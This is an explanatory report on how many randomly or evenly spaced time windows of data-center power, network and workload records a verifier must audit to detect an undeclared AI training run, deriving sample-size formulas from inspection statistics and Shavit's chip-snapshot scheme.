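# Sampling Time Windows of Data-Center Activity to Detect Undeclared AI Training Runs

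## What the verifier is looking for and what the records show

Sampling audits are a proposed way to check whether a data center has carried out an AI training run that a rule prohibits or requires its operator to report. An auditor randomly selects a limited number of time periods from the data center's records and looks for signs of training in each. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that earlier verification methods often relied on random sampling too. They add that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise with such methods, which is one reason most proposals focus only on large training runs.

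The operator runs the data center, and the verifier audits the operator's activity for compliance. The operator may be a company or, under an international agreement, a government. The verifier could be a regulator, a rival state or an international body. Baker and colleagues assume that the operator first declares what its chips have been doing, and that the verifier then checks whether the declarations are accurate and complete. An undeclared training run is one that the operator has left out of its declarations. The data center itself is declared, meaning that the verifier knows where it is and can place instruments or inspectors there. Sampling declared sites cannot reveal a data center that the operator has kept secret.

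### Training and inference

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. In each step of a training run, the chips pass a batch of data through the model, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and exchange these results so that every chip applies the same update. The run repeats this step for weeks or months. Because all the chips must wait for the slowest one at every step, thousands of chips stay synchronized.

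Inference is using a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. The weights stay fixed and requests arrive at irregular times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work never settles into a steady rhythm. The same chips can train or serve a model, so a verifier who has counted the chips in a building still does not know which they are doing.

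### The rule and its legal status

Most proposed rules measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes, as one of its example goals, checking that no known data center contributes to a run above an agreed total. A rule could ban runs above that threshold or only require the operator to report them. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2030, so a threshold that applies to only a few developers today would cover many more within a few years.

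Audits of this kind remain a proposal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes international agreements on AI as "potential", but notes that several jurisdictions, including China and the European Union, already have binding rules on the acceptable use, transparency or testing of AI systems. Scher and Thiergart cite the EU's AI Act and US Executive Order 14110 as policies that consider the size of a training run, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No treaty in force appears to oblige an operator to open its power, network or workload records to sampled audits. It is less clear whether a national regulator could demand such records under its existing powers.

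### How long large runs last

Baker and colleagues call AI development large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Published figures for individual runs are patchy, and some of the best-known ones are old. The figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, come from leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied, as reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Those for Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, cover 54 days during which Meta counted hardware failures, and Cankaya and colleagues use them to estimate how often chips break down. Two smaller runs are more recent. The Decoder gives the chip count for Trinity Large, by the US start-up Arcee AI, and *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a full breakdown for the model of that name. The table also states each run in chip-days (one chip-day is one AI chip working for one day).

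| Run | Chips | Length | Chip-days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 (main phase) | up to 512 Nvidia A100 | about 23 days | about 9,800 | *EngGPT2* |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 Nvidia B300 | 33 days | about 68,000 | The Decoder |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 54 days | about 885,000 | Cankaya and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | about 25,000 Nvidia A100 | 90 to 100 days | 2.25 to 2.5 million | Transformer |

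A chip-day on newer hardware provides more computation than one on older hardware. Transformer quotes an estimate that an H100 is worth about three A100s. Arcee's chief technology officer told VentureBeat that the 33-day Trinity run would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips.

Faster chips have not made frontier runs shorter so far, because developers have used the gains to train larger models. In a study of 38 leading language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects the growth to stop at around nine months (median estimate 8.6, 90% interval 6.1 to 14.2), because hardware and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later and use the improved versions. On current trends, training time will reach this limit in about May 2027, with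 an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The largest runs now also need far more chips than the table suggests. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take at least 200,000 chips. Meanwhile, the time needed for a run of a fixed size keeps falling as data centers grow. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. If that site could use all of its chips efficiently on a single run of that size, the run would last about a day and a half. A verifier therefore cannot tell from the compute threshold alone how long a prohibited run would last.

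### Three kinds of record

The simplest record is a list of power readings. A verifier can clamp a meter onto the cable that feeds a rack or a whole building and log the total draw several times a second, without touching the chips. During training, chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues use five-minute windows at 20 readings a second, so each window contains 6,000 numbers. In a training window, the power draw alternates fairly regularly between high and low, while in an inference window it fluctuates with no lasting rhythm. When the verifier breaks the window down by frequency, training appears as a narrow peak, typically between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, which drifts as the run speeds up or slows down. These descriptions come from a mathematical model of a data center's power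 draw, as nobody has yet published the equivalent test using measurements from a large facility. The meter also records only the rhythm, and some loads other than training have a similar one.

Traffic between machines carries more detail. Cankaya and colleagues, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, distinguish the links between a data center and the outside world from the links inside it. The outside links carry users' prompts, the model's answers and the instructions that start jobs. The internal links carry the datasets that chips read, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the results that chips exchange at each training step. A network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it, can record each message's time, header and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. One window is then a few minutes of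 these records from one link, while the operator keeps the contents in case the verifier asks for them. What the window can reveal depends on where the tap is. Some of Google's chip clusters hold more than 9,000 processors, and an entire frontier training run could take place inside one without its traffic crossing a tap on the links between clusters. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the outside links alone would make it harder for an operator to get the results of a secret run out of the building but would not directly prevent the run.

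Logs of the work performed come closest to a direct answer. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which the operator accounts for the activity of its chips, and Baker and colleagues discuss chips that log traces of their own activity. One window of such a log might cover an hour or a day and would list the job that ran on each group of chips, with its code, its data and the model involved. If the log includes saved checkpoints, the verifier can also re-run the work between two of them and compare the result with the second. Kimpson and colleagues observe that logs on the chips require trust in hardware that the operator controls, whereas an external power meter does not. The power record has the least detail but is the hardest for the operator to tamper with, so a verifier may want several kinds of record at once.

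### Live inspections and audits of stored records

In a live inspection, the verifier looks at what the data center is doing at the time of the visit. Inspectors can count chips, check that meters are still in place and watch jobs run. An inspection can miss a training run if the operator learns of the visit in advance. A verifier who visits on twelve randomly chosen days in a year should expect to arrive during a 30-day run about once. An operator with a few hours' warning could pause the run for that one visit and lose little more than a day.

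In an audit of stored records, pausing after the announcement does not help the operator, because last month's windows are already on file. However, the operator must be unable to rewrite the file after learning which windows the verifier has chosen. Cankaya therefore separates the work into two phases. First, simple devices on the wire fingerprint and timestamp the traffic as it passes, and the verifier receives the fingerprints immediately. Each fingerprint is a commitment, meaning that it is handed over before the sample is drawn. Later, the verifier picks some of the fingerprints, and the operator must supply the contents that match them.

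Examining past activity can also delay detection. A verifier who audits once a year may discover in December a run that ended in February, by which time the operator has had the finished model for ten months. More frequent audits shorten that delay but give the verifier less accumulated evidence each time.

### Why sample at all

Cankaya considers it infeasible to store everything that chips send to one another over the internal network, and expects verifiers to capture random samples. A year of power readings at 20 a second, by contrast, comes to about 630 million numbers, which fit on an ordinary memory stick. For external traffic, Cankaya estimates that a block of 256 chips serving a language model sends out about 96 megabytes a second, or some 29 gigabytes in a five-minute window, and thinks that operators could keep all of it. Where the operator stores the full record, the verifier can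 choose windows months later. Internal traffic is lost unless a device captures it at the time, so the verifier has to choose those windows as the traffic occurs, and the operator must not be able to predict the choice.

The computing needed to check the records limits the verifier more than the price of the equipment that collects them. The equipment looks affordable. Cankaya puts taps on the outside links at less than 0.01% of the price of the data center and estimates 0.2% to 1.5% for taps on the optical links between chips. Re-running recorded work takes roughly as much computing as the work did the first time, and it has to happen on machines that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues envisage only small clusters of these machines. A trusted cluster with one-hundredth of the site's computing power could re-run less than four days' worth of the site's work in a year.

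Confidentiality is another reason to check only a sample of windows. A window's contents may include model weights, training data or users' prompts, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments may regard as national security matters. The designs above try to limit the exposure by giving the verifier only fingerprints and sending the contents to a secure facility for checking. Even so, every window that the operator opens is another chance for a leak, so an operator is more likely to accept an audit of twenty windows than an audit of everything.

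### The question and a running example

The verifier needs to know how many windows to audit to catch a prohibited training run of a given length with a given probability. The example throughout is a 30-day run hidden somewhere in a year of records. Thirty days is close to the length of the Trinity run and about a third the length of GPT-4's, so the example is realistic but harder to detect than many frontier runs.

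If each window is one day long, 30 of the 365 windows contain training, so a randomly drawn window has an 8.2% chance of containing it. With five-minute windows, 8,640 of 105,120 contain training, and the chance is the same. A single audit will therefore most likely miss the run, even if the check always recognizes training. The verifier needs more than one audit, and still more if the check is unreliable or the operator has altered the record.

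## Calculating how many windows to audit

Plant-health inspectors have long calculated how many pieces of fruit to inspect for a good chance of finding a pest if more than a small share of the shipment carries it. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention, gives formulas for this number. A verifier can use the same formulas for a data center by treating each time window as a piece of fruit. But a training run usually fills a continuous stretch of time, whereas pests can turn up anywhere in a shipment, so a verifier who spaces audits evenly can catch the run with about a third as many audits.

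### Random audits

Suppose the record has N windows, L of which contain training, and the verifier audits n windows drawn at random without replacement. Assume for now that the check always flags training and never flags anything else.

The first audit misses the run with probability (N − L)/N. After that miss, N − 1 windows remain and N − L − 1 of them are free of training, so the second audit misses with probability (N − L − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all n audits miss is the product of these fractions, which simplifies to:

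P(miss) = C(N − L, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. The top of the fraction counts the samples that avoid the run, and the bottom counts all possible samples. The formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution. HELM's *The Hypergeometric Distribution* (2008), a text for engineering students, gives the example of a batch of 10 gaskets, 4 of them defective, and calculates that a random sample of 3 has a 0.3 chance of containing exactly 2 defective ones. The chance that the sample contains none is C(6, 3)/C(10, 3) = 20/120, or one in six. A verifier cares most about the chance of finding none, because a single find is enough to expose a run.

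For the 30-day run in a year of day-long windows, N is 365 and L is 30. One audit has an 8.2% chance of catching the run, 12 audits have a 65% chance, and 20 have an 83% chance. The verifier needs 34 audits to raise the chance above 95%.

When the sample is a small part of the record, taking a window out hardly changes what is left. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, makes the same assumption for very large batches of products. Every audit then has nearly the same chance, L/N, of landing in the run, and the formula becomes:

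P(miss) ≈ (1 − L/N)<sup>n</sup>

If p is the detection probability that the verifier wants, solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − L/N)

For the running example and p = 0.95, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0858 = 34.9, which rounds up to 35 audits, one more than the exact answer. For small L/N, ln(1 − L/N) is close to −L/N, so a 95% target needs about 3 × N/L audits, enough for the sample to contain three windows from the run on average. A 99% target needs enough audits to contain 4.6 on average. The running example needs about 19 audits for an 80% chance of detection, 27 for 90%, 35 for 95% and 54 for 99%. Each tenfold cut in the chance of a miss requires about 27 more audits.

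The approximation fails when the sample makes up much of the record. IPPC recommends it only for samples below 5% of the total. For a one-day run in a year of day-long windows, it gives 1,092 audits, three times as many as there are days. Nuclear inspectors use a different shortcut because they often have to sample a large part of a small store. The sample misses each of the L training windows with probability 1 − n/N and misses all of them with probability of about (1 − n/N)<sup>L</sup>, so n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/L</sup>). This gives 347 audits for a one-day run, which is exactly right, and 128 for a seven-day run, which is one too many. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that the agency's approximate formula gives at most three samples more than necessary in any case relevant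 to its inspections.

A verifier might also adapt the IAEA's method to choose L. The agency sets its sample size so that it has a given chance of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The equivalent threshold for AI training is the shortest run that would break the rule, given the number of chips at the site.

### Why the length of a window matters less than it seems

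For the 30-day run, cutting the year into five-minute windows instead of days raises the number of audits only from 34 to 35. IPPC's tables for pest inspection show the same pattern. To have a 95% chance of finding a pest that infests 5% of a shipment, an inspector must examine 45 pieces from a shipment of 100, but 59 from a shipment of either 5,000 or 200,000. The sample size depends on the share of infested pieces, and the size of the shipment stops mattering once it is large. Shorter windows also reduce the amount of record that the operator must open, from 34 days to just under three hours. A verifier who can recognize training from five minutes of data should therefore prefer short windows, both to protect the operator's secrets and to save work.

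The short windows have to come from different parts of the year. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, and a verifier who audits all of them on a single day has only slightly more than an 8.2% chance of finding the run. The same number of audits spread at random over the year would almost certainly find it. Plant inspectors have the same problem with boxed fruit. Pests cluster, so opening every piece in one box reveals little about the other boxes.

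Fixing the share of the record to audit is a poor choice for a related reason. IPPC calculates that if 10% of a lot is infested, a 2% sample will find the pest 19% of the time in a lot of 100 and 99.8% of the time in a lot of 3,000. An agreement that opened 2% of each year's records to audit would allow seven audits with day-long windows and about 2,100 with five-minute windows. The seven audits would catch the 30-day run 45% of the time, while the 2,100 almost certainly would catch it. An agreement should therefore specify both the number of audits and the length of a window.

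If 35 random audits over a year all come back clean, a 30-day run would have had a 95% chance of being found. This is not the probability that no run took place, which also depends on how likely the verifier thought a run was beforehand. If the verifier put the chance of a 30-day run at 10%, the clean audits lower it to about 0.6%. If the verifier put it at 50%, it is still nearly 5%. The audits were more likely to miss shorter runs, and IPPC warns its inspectors that sampling can never prove a pest absent.

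### Audits at even intervals

Random audits are wasteful because some of them land in the same run. Twelve random day-long audits land in a 30-day run about once on average, but in 35% of cases none does, in 39% one does, and in 26% two or more do. If one audit of the run is enough, the others add nothing, and the verifier would prefer a lower chance of missing the run altogether.

Even spacing removes this waste. The verifier picks a random starting point and then audits at a fixed interval, g, a method called systematic sampling. MathWorld's *Systematic Sampling* notes that each unit has the same chance of selection as in a random sample, but that the selected units are no longer independent. EPA (2002), a sampling guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, illustrates the method with 15 units of time arranged in a circle. To choose four, the sampler divides 15 by 4, rounds up to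 an interval of 4, and draws a random start. If the start is unit 7, the sample is units 7, 11, 15 and 4.

The detection probability follows from how the run lies between two audits. Consider the first audit after the run begins. Because the starting point is random, this audit is equally likely to come at any moment in the next g days. It catches the run if it comes within the first L days, while the run is still going. (L can be a length of time here as well as a number of windows, provided that g is in the same unit.) If L is shorter than g, the chance of this is L/g. If L is equal to g or longer, an audit always falls inside the run. In one line:

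P(detection) = min(1, L/g)

Engineers who drill for buried waste use a two-dimensional version of this formula. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Detecting Hot Spots Using Point-Net (Grid) Search Patterns* (2022), if a patch of contamination is no longer than the spacing of the boreholes, the chance of hitting it is its area divided by the area of one grid cell. The standard assumes that the patch could be anywhere and that any borehole that hits it will reveal it. The formula for training runs requires the same two assumptions, with time in place of area.

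For a 95% target, g can be as long as L/0.95, so the verifier needs 0.95 × N/L evenly spaced audits a year. Random sampling needs about 3 × N/L. The table compares the two methods for a year of records and a perfect check. The last column gives the random-sampling figures for five-minute windows. The evenly spaced figures are the same for both window lengths.

| Length of run | Random audits, day-long windows | Evenly spaced audits | Random audits, five-minute windows |
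|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 347 | 347 | about 1,090 |
| 7 days | 127 | 50 | 155 |
| 30 days | 34 | 12 | 35 |
| 90 days | 11 | 4 | 11 |

If windows are a day long, a one-day run fills only one window, so evenly spaced audits are no more likely to catch it than randomly chosen ones. With either method, the verifier must audit 95% of the days to have a 95% chance of detecting the run. If windows are five minutes long, the same run fills 288 adjacent windows, and even spacing again needs about a third as many audits as random selection.

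Even spacing helps more when the verifier wants a higher chance of detection. Thirteen evenly spaced audits a year are certain to catch a 30-day run, since they are less than 30 days apart. The verifier would need to examine 336 of the 365 days to be certain with random day-long audits, because any smaller sample might miss all 30 training days. The advantage almost disappears when the chance of detection is low. Twelve evenly spaced audits catch a three-day run 9.9% of the time, and twelve random ones catch it 9.4% of the time, because random audits rarely land twice in such a short run, which would make the second redundant. The EPA similarly advises that a regular grid is the most efficient way to find a distinct feature of pollution, such as a groundwater plume, unless the feature is smaller than the grid spacing.

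A verifier limited to a fixed number of audits can use the same formulas to calculate the shortest run it can catch with a given probability. Twenty five-minute audits a year at random times have a 95% chance of catching a run of about 51 days. Twenty evenly spaced audits have the same chance of catching a run of just over 17 days. If an operator will accept only twenty windows a year, the verifier can therefore reach a 95% chance of catching a 30-day run by spacing them evenly, but not by choosing them at random.

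### Runs with gaps

Even spacing has an advantage because the run is continuous. With 12 evenly spaced audits, about 30.4 days apart, a continuous 30-day run has a 99% chance of detection. If the run is split into two 15-day pieces scattered over the year, the chance that an audit lands in a given piece is 15/30.4, or 49%, and the chance of catching at least one piece is 74%. The chance of catching at least one falls to 70% for three pieces and 63% for 30 separate days.

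Twelve random audits catch the training 65% of the time in all of these cases. The hypergeometric formula depends on the number of training windows but not on their positions, because the verifier picks the audit windows at random. When the training consists of 30 scattered days, evenly spaced audits behave much like random ones, and 35 are needed to reach 95%, about as many as with random sampling. The scattering makes up for the lack of randomness in the fixed schedule, so the audits can again land on several training days or on none.

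A regular pattern in the training can reduce the chance of detection more than scattering does. The EPA warns against taking air samples every Monday morning if a nearby plant always cleans its ducts then. Data centers have daily and weekly cycles too, since people send fewer requests at night. Suppose an operator trains for eight hours a night for 90 nights, or 30 days of training in total. A verifier who takes a five-minute window every 30 days, always at the same time of day, gets three windows. Either all three fall during the nightly training or none do, so the chance of detection is only one in three. If the time of day varied at random from one audit to the next, the chance would be 70%. An interval that is not a whole number of days reduces this problem, but a pattern the verifier has not thought of could still match the audit schedule.

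Stratified sampling is a compromise between evenly spaced and random audits. The verifier divides the year into equal periods and draws one random window from each. The audits cannot bunch together as badly as in a purely random sample, and no fixed cycle of activity can line up with them. IPPC expects stratified sampling to improve detection in almost every case where it is feasible and recommends it for pests that cluster. For a continuous 30-day run and five-minute windows, a 95% chance of detection takes about 17 audits, one in each three-week period, compared with 12 evenly spaced audits or 35 random ones. The 95% is an average over all possible starting dates. A run that straddled the boundary between two periods in the way least favorable to the verifier would have about a 91% chance of detection.

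Even spacing requires the fewest audits to catch an operator who ignores the schedule and trains without a break. But an operator who knows the interval can work out every later date from the first audit, so even spacing is much safer with stored records, where the verifier can pick the starting point at random after the period is over. If the verifier cannot rule out long gaps in the training, the table's figures for random sampling are a safer basis for an agreement, because they hold however the same amount of training is spread over the period.

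### Imperfect checks

The check itself may fail. Let d be the window detection rate, the chance that a window containing training is flagged. An audit now exposes the run only if it lands on a training window, with probability L/N, and the check then recognizes the training, with probability d. The chance per audit is dL/N, and the sample size becomes:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − dL/N)

IPPC uses the same formula and calls d the efficacy of detection. It advises inspectors not to assume 100% efficacy, since a plant may carry a disease without symptoms and people make mistakes. In its tables, an inspector who wants a 95% chance of finding a 5% infestation must examine 59 pieces if the check is perfect and 119 if it works half the time. Halving d roughly doubles the sample size because, when dL/N is small, a 95% target requires a sample of about 3N/(dL).

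An imperfect check also reduces the advantage of even spacing over random sampling. Twelve evenly spaced audits land in a 30-day run at most once, so a check that works half of the time catches the run in only 49% of cases. To reach 95%, the verifier must shorten the interval until four or five audits fall within the run. Random sampling already produces some repeat hits, which are redundant when the check is perfect but give an imperfect check more chances to succeed. The next table gives the number of five-minute audits needed for a 95% chance of catching the 30-day run.

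| Window detection rate d | Random audits | Evenly spaced audits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 12 |
| 90% | 39 | 19 |
| 50% | 72 | 54 |
| 25% | 145 | 128 |
| 10% | 363 | 347 |

If the check is slightly flawed, the random design requires four more audits and the evenly spaced design requires seven more. At a rate of 10%, the two designs require almost the same number of audits.

Published detection rates cover much of this range. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a hardware study, reports a check that flags at least 99.9% of training windows in every group of evasion tests. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a whole data center's power draw and detected at least 96% of five-minute training windows when the operator did not try to hide the training, but as few as 27% under the most effective disguise. Under the formula for random audits, a 96% detection rate requires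 37 audits a year, and a 27% rate requires 134. Even 134 audits cover only about 11 hours of power readings, which a verifier could analyze on a laptop. That many audits would be a heavy burden if each one meant re-running the recorded work.

The formula also requires the checks to succeed or fail independently. This is doubtful for windows from a single run, because a feature of the run that causes one check to miss it may cause every check to miss it. If so, 134 audits would not give a 95% chance of detection, and adding more might not help.

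With day-long windows, a verifier can audit every window and still miss a run, and auditing again won't help because the same check on the same window gives the same answer. If a run lasts one day and the check works 90% of the time, auditing all 365 days gives only a 90% chance of catching it. For small records, IPPC accounts for an imperfect check by counting only the infested units that an inspector would detect by examining every unit. For the 30-day run and a check that works half of the time, this means treating the record as if it had 15 training days. The exact hypergeometric formula then gives 65 audits, fewer than the 72 in the table.

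### False alarms and second hits

Checks can also flag windows that contain no training, and more audits produce more of these false alarms. If a check flags 1% of such windows, the rate Kimpson and colleagues used for single windows, then 35 audits of a year without any training have a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With 145 audits the chance is 77%, so the verifier needs a way to tell real detections from false alarms.

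A verifier could act only when two windows are flagged. IPPC calls the number of finds that an inspector tolerates the acceptance number. It is usually zero for dangerous pests, and the calculations so far have all used zero. If it is raised to one, random audits can do better than evenly spaced ones. Twelve evenly spaced audits can never land twice in a 30-day run, because they are more than 30 days apart, whereas twelve random day-long audits do so 26% of the time. ASTM likewise finds random boreholes more efficient than a grid when an investigator needs two hits on a small target. A verifier who plans for two hits from the start can shorten the interval between evenly spaced audits. With a perfect check, 24 of them have a 95% chance of landing twice in the run, while random sampling needs 53 audits for the same chance.

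The verifier can do less work by keeping the original 12 or 35 audits and checking a few neighboring windows only after a flag. A training run that produced one flagged window should also fill the hours before and after it, while a false alarm caused by random noise should not recur there. ASTM recommends the same step at waste sites, where a find leads to sampling on a denser grid around it. This procedure would not clear an honest operator whose permitted work resembles training for days at a time, since the neighboring windows would be flagged too.

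### Detection within a deadline

The sample sizes so far give the chance of finding a run at some point, possibly long after it has finished. A verifier who wants to stop the run has to find it while it is still going. Suppose that audits take place at random times, at an average rate of λ per day, and that each one examines what the data center is doing at that moment. The number of audits in any t days then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λt, and the chance that there are none is e<sup>−λt</sup>. With a perfect check, the chance of catching the run within t days of its start is therefore:

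P(detection within t days) = 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

IPPC gives the same expression for large shipments, with the average number of infested pieces in the sample in place of λt. A 95% chance of detection requires λt to be 3.0, as in the rule of thumb for random audits. To catch a run within seven days, λ must therefore be 0.43 a day, or about 156 audits a year. A 14-day deadline requires about 78 audits a year, a 30-day deadline about 36, and a one-day deadline nearly 1,100.

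These figures closely match those for catching short runs afterwards. Finding any run within seven days of its start takes as many random audits as finding a seven-day run in stored records, because in both cases an average of three audits must fall within a seven-day period. For a 30-day run, a seven-day deadline raises the number of audits needed from 35 to 156, because only audits of the first seven days count, whereas an audit of any of the 30 days can expose the run after it ends. The verifier does not know when a run might start, so every week of the year needs an average of three audits, even though most weeks will contain no run. About 13 of the 156 audits fall within the 30-day run, but those after the first week come too late.

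A less strict deadline may be enough. With 36 random audits a year, a 30-day run has a 95% chance of being detected before it ends and a 78% chance of being detected before it is half finished. With 73 audits a year, the chance of detection in the first half rises to 95%. The value of detecting a run early depends on how useful the partly trained model already is to the operator.

Delays in the analysis use up part of the deadline. If the verifier needs two days to check a window, a seven-day deadline leaves only five days for a useful audit, and the required number of audits rises from 156 a year to about 219. An imperfect check has the same effect as auditing less often. If a check works with probability d, the effective audit rate falls from λ to dλ, so a check that works half of the time doubles the required number from 156 to 312.

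Even spacing also helps here. Auditing every 7.4 days, or 50 times a year, gives a 95% chance of catching a continuous run within a week of its start, and auditing every seven days guarantees it. But these audits are live, so an operator who has seen two can predict the third. The figure of 50 therefore holds only if operators do not adjust their training to the schedule.

Reviewing stored records on a regular schedule avoids much of this problem. At the end of each week, the verifier could audit one random five-minute window from that week's record, for a total of 52 audits a year. A continuous run that starts midweek may escape the first audit, since only part of that week contains training. If the run continues through the whole of the following week, any window from that week exposes it, provided the check is perfect. The verifier would thus catch every continuous run of two weeks or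 more within 14 days of its start, with a third of the audits that random timing requires for a seven-day deadline. The operator would learn the time of each audited window only after it had passed.

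## Short runs on many chips and long runs on few

The calculations so far take the length of a run as given, but the operator can partly choose it. Suppose a rule prohibits a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak rate of an Nvidia H100. The run then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is about 29 days on 100,000 chips, or 2.9 days on a million if the training software can keep them all busy.

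A verifier who audits a whole site at random moments needs about ten times as many audits to catch the faster run. The 29-day run fills 7.9% of the year, so a 95% chance of detecting it takes 37 audits. The 2.9-day run fills 0.79% of the year and takes 377. If the verifier plans for the slower run and makes only 37 audits, the faster one has about a 75% chance of escaping detection. With evenly spaced audits, the number needed still rises tenfold, from 12 to 120.

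### One chip at one moment

The verifier can avoid this problem by picking a random chip as well as a random moment, and examining only what that chip was doing then. A stock of a million chips has 365 million chip-days a year. The run uses 0.79% of them whether it takes a tenth of the chips for 29 days or all of them for 2.9 days. Each sample therefore has the same chance of landing in the run, and 377 samples are enough in both cases.

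| Chips in the run | Length of run | Random audits of the whole site | Random samples of one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 2 | 377 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 37 | 377 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 377 | 377 |

All these figures are for a 95% chance of detection at a site with a million chips. The two methods need the same number in the last row because the run then uses every chip, so looking at any one chip is as good as looking at all of them. The whole-site figures in the first two rows assume that the check can recognize training when only 1% or 10% of the chips take part, which would be hard with a single power meter on a large building.

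In general, if a run takes W chip-days and the stock contains C chips, the usual formula for random audits gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − W/(365C))

For a 95% target, the number of samples the verifier needs is about three times the stock's yearly chip-days divided by the run's chip-days. This number no longer depends on the run's length except through its chip-days, but it now grows with the size of the stock. The same run requires 37 samples in a stock of 100,000 chips and 3,778 in a stock of ten million. Smaller runs require more samples. Trinity Large took about 68,000 chip-days, so finding a run of that size in a stock of a million chips would require roughly 16,000 samples.

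The number of samples needed also depends on how fast the chips run. At the H100's full peak rate, the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run would take only 1.2 million chip-days, and the number of samples needed would rise from 377 to 944. A cautious verifier should therefore assume that the operator uses the chips efficiently.

Finishing quickly still gives the operator one advantage, because the verifier has less time to intervene. If the verifier takes the 377 samples live, at random times over the year, there is about an even chance in both cases that the first hit comes within the first quarter of the run. A hit by then leaves the verifier about three weeks in the slower run, but only about two days in the faster one.

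### When one chip is enough

Sampling single chips works only if one chip's window can expose the run. From a window that shows a chip training, the verifier can't tell whether the chip belongs to a prohibited run on 100,000 chips or a permitted experiment on eight. If the operator must declare every training job, an undeclared job of any size is a violation, so a single window can be enough. If the rule covers only large runs, the verifier also needs a way to link the chip to the rest of the run.

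Physical measurements of one chip do not obviously provide that link. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* notes that frontier training uses many chips and machines, and that other researchers envisage checking the physical signature of a whole cluster. A chip's memory is more informative, because in a large run each chip holds part of the model's weights, which depend on the training that produced them.

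### Shavit's proposal

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a verification scheme on this fact and worked out how many chips an inspector would need to examine. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme includes measures on the chip, in the data center and in the supply chain.

The chip's firmware, its built-in software, interrupts the work at random moments and copies the weights in memory. The moments have to be random because an operator who could predict them could replace the weights just beforehand. The operator keeps the copy, called a weight snapshot, and the firmware computes a hash of it, which serves as a commitment. The chip either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

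The data center's operator keeps a transcript of every training run, containing its settings, its data in order and a series of checkpoints. When the verifier finds a hash on a chip, the operator must produce a transcript that accounts for it. The two sides then check the transcript on a cluster they both trust, partly by re-running short segments of the training. The operator needs transcripts even for small runs, because a hash without a transcript could have come from a small run or a large one.

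In Shavit's proposal, governments track every data-center chip from the factory onwards and record its owner in a directory. The verifier picks chips at random from this directory. An inspector either visits the site or has the chips brought to a neutral place, then confirms the serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat its protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice. The inspector therefore needs to reach only one chip from each large run.

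### Deriving the sample size

Equation 1 in the paper gives the number of chips to inspect:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × T<sub>m</sub>/T

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the number of chips that the verifier inspects in each monitoring period.
- p is the detection probability that the verifier wants.
- H is the size of the training run in operations.
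- a is the number of operations that one chip performs per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips that the operator owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots that each chip saves per day.
- T<sub>m</sub> is the length of a monitoring period in days. The verifier wants to catch a run no later than this many days after it ends.

One chip performs aT operations during the run, so the operator needs at least H/(aT) chips. A chip drawn at random from the stock is one of them with probability H/(aTC). Shavit assumes that training uses each chip in the run at its full rate. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic for the verifier because it minimizes the number of chips in the run.

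The inspected chip must also have saved a snapshot during the run. Snapshots occur at random times, like the live audits described earlier, so the chance that a chip saves at least one in T<sub>m</sub> days is 1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance q that one inspection exposes the run:

q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>)

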